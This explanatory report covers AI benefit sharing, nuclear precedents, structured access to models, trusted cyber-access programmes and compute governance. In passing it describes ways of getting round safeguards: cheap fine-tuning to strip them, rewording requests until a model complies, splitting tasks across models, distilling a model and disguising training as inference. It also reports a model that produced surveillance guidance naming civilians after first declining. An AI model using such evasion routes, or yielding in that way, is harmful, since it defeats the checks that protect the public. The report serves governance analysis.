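No world government can make two rival states honour a bargain, so both must find it worth keeping. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when both would keep it. Two states, a leader and a laggard, start some number of steps apart. In each round, both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful advance or cause an accident that harms both states. Any advance could be the breakthrough, an AI so powerful that it changes the balance between them. The state that reaches the breakthrough first gains from then on, and the other loses.

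Under the deal, the leader hands over one older advance each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. Both advance at the same speed, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both race. Unlike the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each side chooses only once, this one has many rounds, so each state can punish the other for cheating.

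Both states can gain from this. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Accidents are also rarer because only one state is experimenting.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but often neither side could trust the deal. If the laggard gets all the money at once, it can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the gap widens as the leader advances and the laggard stands still. Suppose the laggard would give up for good once it was ten steps behind, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying after that. At nine steps, the laggard can see that the payments are about to end, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at eight steps, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier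 step, back to the start.

Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap between leader and laggard steady. The laggard can always go back to racing with as good a chance of winning as before, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep sharing. Payments tend to fail when ordinary advances come quickly and the breakthrough is far off, but under some other conditions they work and technology sharing doesn't.

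Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard, but it has the same weakness as money. A country that uses a model without learning how to build one falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing becomes less credible. Sharing know-how makes the bargain most credible, but it also does the most to equip a competitor and carries a much higher risk of misuse than hosted access.

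### How far apart, and how closely watched?

A laggard that is close behind may prefer to break the deal and try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear and may keep its advances to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing an advance in each round, and each advance has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average to reach it. Both sides keep the deal only when the gap is exactly two steps. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one step, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more.

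Higher stakes can make a deal easier. In that example, the penalty for losing the race is four times the cost of research per round. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty to a quarter of its original size, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

The gap doesn't always have to be medium-sized for the race to slow. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up research without any deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share even with a laggard that can't catch up, just to stop it from experimenting. But if ordinary advances are worth a great deal compared with the harm from accidents, both states race whatever the gap. AI companies already earn billions of dollars a quarter from ordinary uses, so this discouraging case may be the realistic one.

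The deal can survive imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. Openly using its discoveries would reveal the cheating, and so would an accident, so secret research isn't worthwhile if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are severe. In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made an advance, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the deal collapses even though no one cheated. Each version hides information from only one side. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating. Such cheating would require staff and computing power that are hard to hide.

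A more serious weakness is that the model ends at the breakthrough. The laggard knowingly lets its rival reach it first, and nothing binds the leader afterwards. A government that expected the breakthrough to bring military dominance might refuse the deal, however much technology it received beforehand.

The model also barely applies to most low- and middle-income countries. They have no realistic chance of winning the race, so a leader seldom needs to offer them anything in exchange for restraint. The argument fits China best, and perhaps the Gulf states.

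### Offers to countries that can't race

A leader may want other things from smaller countries, such as laws against misuse, secure data centres or support for common safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy, fund or build advanced AI and supply it to countries the market serves badly. The proposal is partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries.

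To earn membership, a country might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Ho and colleagues, who include Trager, also suggest that a neutral group with capable AI of its own could slow a race by making it less disastrous for any one country to fall behind. They present both ideas as more speculative than the aim of spreading benefits.

They also doubt that the Collaborative would be the best way to help poor countries, which often lack the schools, power supply and local businesses to make use of AI. Any system powerful enough to affect a race would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use such a system for non-peaceful ends, but those could be the states whose restraint matters most.

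A separate international body could set safety standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. Countries that met the standards could get access to AI or compute, and those that didn't could lose customers. Ho and colleagues compare this to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without international safety certification.

Two governments could also make a bargain without any new institution. The United States, for example, could give an ally monitored access to a model that isn't on public sale in return for tighter controls on dangerous AI. The provider could limit the model to certain tasks, offer one at least a generation behind the best, or cut off access if the ally broke its promise. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would extend the idea to a coalition whose members regulate AI at home, agree not to spread harmful capabilities, and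 share benefits to make up for the cost of the rules.

A government asked to give up its own frontier programme would probably want more than access, perhaps a vote on how the leader uses its most advanced systems. Rewards for restraint can also backfire, because a country might start a programme to collect the reward for stopping it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a more hostile world, in which states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They list benefit sharing as a possible way to help those states move to a verifiable agreement, but leave the question to future research.

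### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology should help others use it peacefully. The policy became known as Atoms for Peace. In 1957, it led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this into a formal bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states objected to a treaty that let five countries keep the bomb and offered the rest nothing. The superpowers revised the draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA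 inspections. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, and all parties agree to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, but set no deadline.

Stafford and Trager see this history as an example of their middle-sized gap. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because several countries could have built a bomb within about a decade, while most others were far enough from one to prefer help with energy to pursuing one. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States did not commit to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers strengthened the link by making aid conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

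About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty explains only part of this, since American protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the system failed to stop several countries but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

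The treaty kept other countries out of the race but didn't stop the leading ones, which went on adding warheads for most of the Cold War. It is therefore a better precedent for limiting the number of AI competitors than for slowing a race between the United States and China.

### Did nuclear aid spread the bomb?

Critics argue that Atoms for Peace helped countries develop the weapons it was supposed to prevent. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, and concluded that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

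In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied more dangerous help: weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two materials used in bombs. In data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, such help raised the risk that a country would acquire nuclear weapons by more than 700%. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries, the increase was more than 1,200%. These figures cover acquiring weapons, not starting a programme, and exclude help with ordinary power reactors.

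Power reactors are the subject of Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and compared such countries with the rest:

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
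| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 9% |

Industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be capable of a weapons programme, which could explain why the top row seems to support the critics. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be chance. In most of Miller's other statistical models, their odds were slightly lower than those of other countries. But the percentages represent only about 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with energy programmes, so Miller could have missed a moderate effect.

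Miller thinks energy programmes make a bomb easier to build but harder to get away with. Reactors attract spies, usually come with foreign suppliers and inspectors, and give a country something to lose. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear energy, but found that reactors using American fuel were cheaper, and that fuel came with inspections.

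These restraints sometimes failed. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built bombs while they had energy programmes, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. Miller also attributes the weak link between energy programmes and weapons largely to governments that feared a strong link and attached conditions to their exports, so the finding doesn't support sharing without conditions.

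The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of help. Some of the suppliers in Kroenig's data wanted to strengthen the recipient. The Soviet Union helped China partly to deter an American attack, not in exchange for restraint. Even so, only four of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list have built a bomb: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The agreements Fuhrmann studied are harder to discount, but more than 20 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never started building a power reactor, so they had no power supply to lose. As Stafford and Trager note, Fuhrmann also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

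The safest reading is that suppliers should keep back the means of making bomb material, and that other help is less dangerous when the recipient accepts inspections and depends on the supplier. Taiwan, for example, held back largely because it couldn't do without American fuel and protection. Stafford and Trager's deal, however, relies on the laggard's continued ability to race, not its dependence, to keep the leader sharing. A smaller country might accept an AI bargain on terms like Taiwan's, but a close rival such as China almost certainly wouldn't.

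### Where the comparison fails

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier lasting influence. A provider of hosted AI has similar influence, but loses it once it hands over the model's weights. Inspectors can measure stocks of uranium and plutonium and notice if some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Chips are easier to count than files, but counting them doesn't show what they are computing, so that has to be verified in other ways.

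A request for an enrichment plant is a warning sign when it comes from a country with only a few reactors, because enriching its own uranium would save it little or no money. An order for 10,000 AI chips isn't a similar warning, since many kinds of customers buy the same chips. These chips are mostly used for civilian work, so refusing to sell them to a country would hurt it far more than refusing it an enrichment plant.

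Nuclear inspectors also have a physical quantity to measure. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. The same machines can produce both, as the long dispute over Iran's programme has shown, but everyone agrees on what each enrichment level means. There is no such agreement about AI, and many of its abilities are dual-use. Laws can set a limit in FLOP, but Ho and colleagues point out that a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

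Without a clear line, it is hard to write down what a country has promised not to do. Stafford and Trager's bargain has the same difficulty. In their model, ordinary research produces the breakthrough without warning, so each older advance the leader shares also brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough.

Nuclear suppliers have mostly kept to common rules. Miller counted 12 countries that made fuel for the most common type of power reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which calls for IAEA inspections as a condition of export. AI has no such group, and Chinese developers give away capable models. If the United States offered Kenya last year's model in exchange for stricter laws, Kenya could download a Chinese one instead without promising anything. To win a real commitment, a supplier would have to offer something that can't be downloaded, such as its strongest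 hosted models or a large amount of compute.

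## How does structured access limit misuse, and where does it fail?

A supplier that keeps its strongest models on its own servers can set conditions on every use of them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for this arrangement when AI researchers were mostly debating whether to publish a model's weights, its code or only a description. Shevlane thought this debate overlooked that a model is a tool as well as information. People can use a tool without owning it, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

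Publishing only part of the information works badly with a dual-use technology, because users who know enough to run the model can use it for any purpose, while the rest can't run it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. The release was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full chatbot.

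Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or simply turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would be free of the use controls. Shevlane also considered locks for downloaded models, such as weights that work only with a secret key, but preferred to keep models on the provider's servers because a developer can't see what happens on someone else's machine.

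### From sign-up to ban

A commercial service today has several layers of control, and each works best against a different kind of misuser.

Before giving someone access to a model, the provider can run a know-your-customer check to verify their identity and intended use. For an ordinary account, this may require little more than contact details and a payment card. Security professionals who want fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models have to show a passport or other government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Such checks keep out people the provider has already banned and discourage people who would misuse a model only if they could stay anonymous. But they don't establish everything a government might want to know. When a US order barred foreigners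 from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

Users then accept terms of use. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. The company judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Terms don't deter a criminal, but they restrain a legitimate business that might otherwise take on risky work or resell its access. They also give the provider grounds to close an account.

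A skilled user might try to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Providers can decline to offer fine-tuning for their strongest models, or check the customer's training data and test the altered model before anyone uses it.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which stops people who act on impulse or give up easily. This training works less well against people who keep rewording their requests, like the user who got Claude to produce surveillance guidance naming ten civilians after it first declined. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Because they are separate from the main model, a user who persuades the model to help still has to get past them.

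A misuser may spread an attack over many requests that each look innocent, so the provider has to keep records and look for patterns to catch it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promises to log whenever a person views the data and not to train new models on it. But to use these models, a foreign bank or ministry without an exemption still has to let an American company hold a month of its requests.

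When the provider finds abuse, it can close the account, and it can withdraw an ability from all users if that ability proves too dangerous. Bans stop careless offenders better than organised ones. For example, the reseller that gave life scientists hidden access to Claude was back within days. The provider also can't take back code that the model has already written.

Misuse by a recipient government is the hardest kind to stop, because identity checks and local law do little to constrain a government. The classifiers Anthropic introduced in June 2026 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, but not surveillance. A security service compiling dossiers on dissidents would mainly have to get past the model's refusals and avoid being noticed in the logs.

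### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small group of vetted partners got access to Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted and the strongest hacking ability of any model at the time. Both use the same weights, so the difference lies in how the service handles requests.

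When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Providers can also lift one set of safeguards and keep another. Anthropic planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on.

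A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to make such a model generally available. By launch day, it considered its own safeguards strong enough. The evidence came largely from attempts at jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get round a model's safeguards. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. Testers in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

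These are good results, but single requests are an easy test, because a determined attacker would try many times and adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker before the attack grows large.

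### The safety margin

A classifier has to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, but there is no sharp boundary between them. Fixing a known bug is harmless and building a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous, but a search for vulnerabilities could be either. Anthropic sets the line well on the harmless side, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

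The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will get through because it looks slightly more innocent than it is. It also limits the damage from a small gap in the safeguards, since someone who gets through may reach only requests that were harmless anyway. By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classed this as a minor breach that didn't expose the model's most dangerous abilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

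Ordinary users pay for the margin because misuse is rare. Suppose a million people use a model in a day, and 100 of them want help with a serious attack. One classifier catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else. The provider then widens the margin until it catches the last attacker, but now it blocks 5% of honest users:

| | Attackers blocked | Honest users blocked | Attackers as a share of all blocked users |
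|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Wide margin | 100 of 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Even with the narrow margin, about 99 out of 100 blocked users have done nothing wrong, because honest users outnumber attackers by almost 10,000 to one. Stopping the last attacker means interrupting about 40,000 more honest people. Those interruptions are a small harm compared with a power grid shutdown, but a large one compared with a defaced website. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's ceiling of 5% of sessions suggests that the wide margin is realistic. Because most blocked users are honest, a single flag from a classifier is weak evidence, and a provider needs a pattern of requests or a person's judgment before it closes an account.

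When a safeguard wrongly flags a harmless request, falling back to a weaker model does less harm than refusing, since the user still gets an answer. But the answer may be worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) explains that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards stepped in on tasks unrelated to hacking. The fallback model can also be the weak point. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of that release ran on the fallback model. Customers could already use that model directly, so these breaks matter less than they might seem.

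Better classifiers can narrow the margin. In early tests, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks weren't needed for safety, but outsiders can count blocks far more easily than they can check robustness.

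### Access for vetted users

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. The reasoning is that people who defend computer systems need many of the abilities that the public classifiers block. Vetting should remove most attackers, so nearly every block on a vetted user would be a mistake that hinders useful work.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing its Mythos models with defenders, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June it added about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. There was still no formal way to apply. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

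Anthropic gave new members access only after they met its security requirements. It also chose organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it favours global suppliers over national institutions. Ghana has about 35 million people, so even an attack on its entire electricity grid would affect far fewer than 100 million.

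The new members come from more than 15 countries. Anthropic didn't name them, but the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Neither of these organizations is based in a low- or middle-income country, nor is any launch partner that Anthropic named, though some of the unnamed members may be.

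In October Anthropic replaced this selection with a programme to which security teams can apply. Glasswing members moved to its highest level. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can join, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations; identity check and basic account security; decision usually due in two days |
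| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users; background checks and proof of experience; decision due in two weeks, but delayed by demand |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations only, up to 25 users; case-by-case review with the US government; no target date |
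| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks | Approved defenders; identity check, monitoring and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research and testing exploits | As for Blue, with access to models trained for cybersecurity |

A bank or a lone researcher in a lower-income country can qualify for Anthropic's lowest level, provided the company offers its services there. To qualify for the next level, a small testing firm needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, evidence of recent work and at least two testers with recognised certificates. The course and exam for one accepted certificate, OSCP, cost more than $1,500 per person. These requirements screen out newly created front companies, but they also favour firms in countries with an established security industry.

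OpenAI trains separate models for its most sensitive users, while Anthropic mostly changes the safeguards on its general ones. Reports disagree on whether OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it does, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes them as still in place. Test results suggest Blue changes little for the most sensitive requests. The public version of Sol answered 1.5% of them and the Blue version about 2%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable therefore probably needs Daybreak Red.

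OpenAI trained its latest specialised model, released in November, to stay within the limits that a researcher sets for a test, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This extra control should help when a tester who is authorised to attack one system might stray into another, but it does nothing to stop someone who lies about being authorised.

OpenAI also pays for access on a larger scale, committing $1 billion in September to subsidised models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The training and support could matter more than the subsidy where organisations lack the staff to install a patch.

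### Sharing the result instead of the model

Some organisations could benefit from a strong model without sending it a request. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. It returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers don't need to join the verification programme. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products in the same way.

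This is a promising form of benefit sharing, because it spreads the protection more widely than the ability to attack. A hospital group could buy the service from a local security firm and receive finished repairs. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the provider needs to know that customers are scanning their own code. The service also covers only the problems its designer planned for, so a hospital trying to secure an unusual medical device might still need a specialist with direct access.

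### Who decides?

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI companies. Shevlane replies that free access lets people use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Free access also doesn't necessarily help the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police still make the arrests, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to watch the boss. Governments or independent bodies, rather than AI companies, could set the rules for access.

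Even if open release doesn't spread power evenly, that doesn't justify leaving decisions about access to a company. Anthropic can withdraw access to its security programme at its own discretion when it sees activity that breaks its rules. It reviews applicants for the highest level with the US government, and no other government has an equivalent role. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be a better place for large cybersecurity projects. Shevlane proposed a similar central service in 2022, which would host models from many developers and set consistent rules for access. It would also help universities and small developers that can't afford to run every layer of structured access themselves.

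### How serious is a jailbreak?

Someone will eventually find a way round almost any safeguard, so providers and governments need to know which failures are urgent. In June 2026 the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of Amazon's technique, at a time when the industry had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

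| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak unlocks abilities that greatly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | The method is well known and available online |

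Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, because Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one. Capability gain is the marginal risk from a jailbreak, so it depends on what else is available. A jailbreak of Mythos 5 that scored high in June would score lower now that people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if it could do the same damage.

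The last two criteria measure how quickly a jailbreak might spread among ordinary criminals. They are less useful for judging the threat from an intelligence service, which can hire specialists and make thousands of attempts. If the scores were added up, a jailbreak that only such a service could use might look minor. Anthropic's outline doesn't specify how to combine the scores, but it commits Anthropic to starting work on a fix as soon as the company confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

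### False identities, divided tasks and copied models

Some misusers don't need a jailbreak because they can pose as someone the provider trusts. US prosecutors found that North Korean IT workers had used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies, even though those employers had interviews and payroll records to help verify who they were. A government can also give its own officers genuine passports in false names. Outsiders may also steal an approved user's account, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI require extra account security. Identity checks therefore hinder a lone criminal much more than a state.

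Dividing a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks is harder to counter. A provider can spot the pattern in its logs if one account does all the work, but someone can spread it across several accounts or providers. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't lets people accomplish things neither model would do alone. Each provider sees only its own part of the work. Providers could share information about suspicious customers, but that would also expose more of their honest customers' work.

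Rivals can also use a model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. A successful copy escapes the provider's controls, since its owner can sell it or give it away without safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect distillation, and suspicious requests go to the weaker model. Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each user can send, which makes copying slower and easier to notice. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. At 1,000 exchanges a day, that would take a single account more than 35 years, so a copier needs many accounts. This gives the provider more chances to detect the copying, but honest companies with many employees also send huge numbers of requests.

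## Can shared computing power be kept to agreed uses?

Structured access works because the provider runs the model and sees every request. People with their own computing power can run any model they have a copy of without going through a provider. A supplier that wants to set terms for the use of shared compute therefore has to enforce those terms through the chips or the data centre that houses them.

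### Why chips are a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone who has those as files can copy them at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else.

Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they need so much electricity. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast each type runs. Very few companies make them. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market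 for data-centre AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Making comparable chips in secret would be extremely hard.

Governments can use their control over compute to see who is able to build advanced AI, for example by making cloud companies report very large training runs. They can also allocate compute, perhaps to defensive research or to countries that have little, and enforce rules by refusing compute to developers that break them. Sharing compute is a form of allocation, but a supplier that wants the recipient to keep to the terms also needs some way to monitor use and enforce those terms.

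These measures work better for large clusters than for small ones. A thousand H100s need 1.3 megawatts, little enough to go unnoticed on an ordinary industrial estate. At the same power use per chip, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023. Even for a huge data centre, a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the machines are training a model or storing files.

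### Giving chips or renting them out

A supplier that gives chips away can no longer decide who uses them. If it rents out cloud compute instead, its own staff run the machines and can end the service the same day.

A supplier can also build its own data centre in the recipient country. Local users then get a faster connection, and health records can stay in the country, while the supplier's staff control the network. But the local police could enter the building, and the government could seize the chips if relations broke down.

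Renting is safer for the supplier and easier for a university, which doesn't have to find 1.3 megawatts of reliable power. It is less suitable for a ministry that fears being cut off. As a compromise, the country could own a small cluster for essential services and rent the rest of its computing power.

### What a cloud provider can check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how a cloud company could act as an intermediary between a government and an AI developer, much as banks do in combating money laundering.

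The provider first runs a know-your-customer check. If a company wants thousands of chips, the provider needs to know who owns it as well as its name and plans, because smugglers and blacklisted firms use shell companies. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 was meant to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

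Next, the provider adds up how much compute the customer has used. The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so the provider doesn't have to open any of the customer's files. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in typical training work, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. At that rate, one chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

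Laws set a threshold above which a training run brings extra duties, such as reporting. The executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP, as does California's SB 53, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ on rented H100s would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider could hardly miss an order of that size, but a customer could split it among several providers, so somebody has to be able to combine their records to detect it.

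A large computing bill doesn't show whether the customer used the chips to train a model or to answer questions from millions of people, which is called inference. Power use helps distinguish the two. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), thousands of chips run at or near full power for days or months during training, and brief pauses can cut a site's consumption to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds. During inference, consumption varies irregularly with users' demand.

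Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on a single Nvidia H200. A sensor measured the chip's power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, producing 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work in these recordings with 97% accuracy, even for models that hadn't been used to build it. Training was especially easy to recognise from the step that adjusts the model's weights. Because the sensor is outside the chip, the operator can't fake its readings in software, as it could with the chip's built-in sensors. But the 97% figure excludes another 680 recordings in which Gargiulo disguised training as inference.

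Disguised training is a harder test for detection methods, and an operator with something to hide will try it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts more emphasis on these cases, which make up 59 of its 93 examples of training. Its method uses readings that don't slow the chips down. An earlier system identified inference with 87–93% accuracy but had an overhead of at least 1,200%, which no commercial provider would accept.

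It is also harder to identify a workload from a whole data centre's power use than from one chip's, because many customers' jobs overlap. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the repeating pattern of a large training run in the site's total consumption, and estimates how much an operator would have to spend to hide it. It uses simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial at a real site. The difference between training and inference is becoming less clear, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding the good attempts. Most of the compute in such a run can go to inference.

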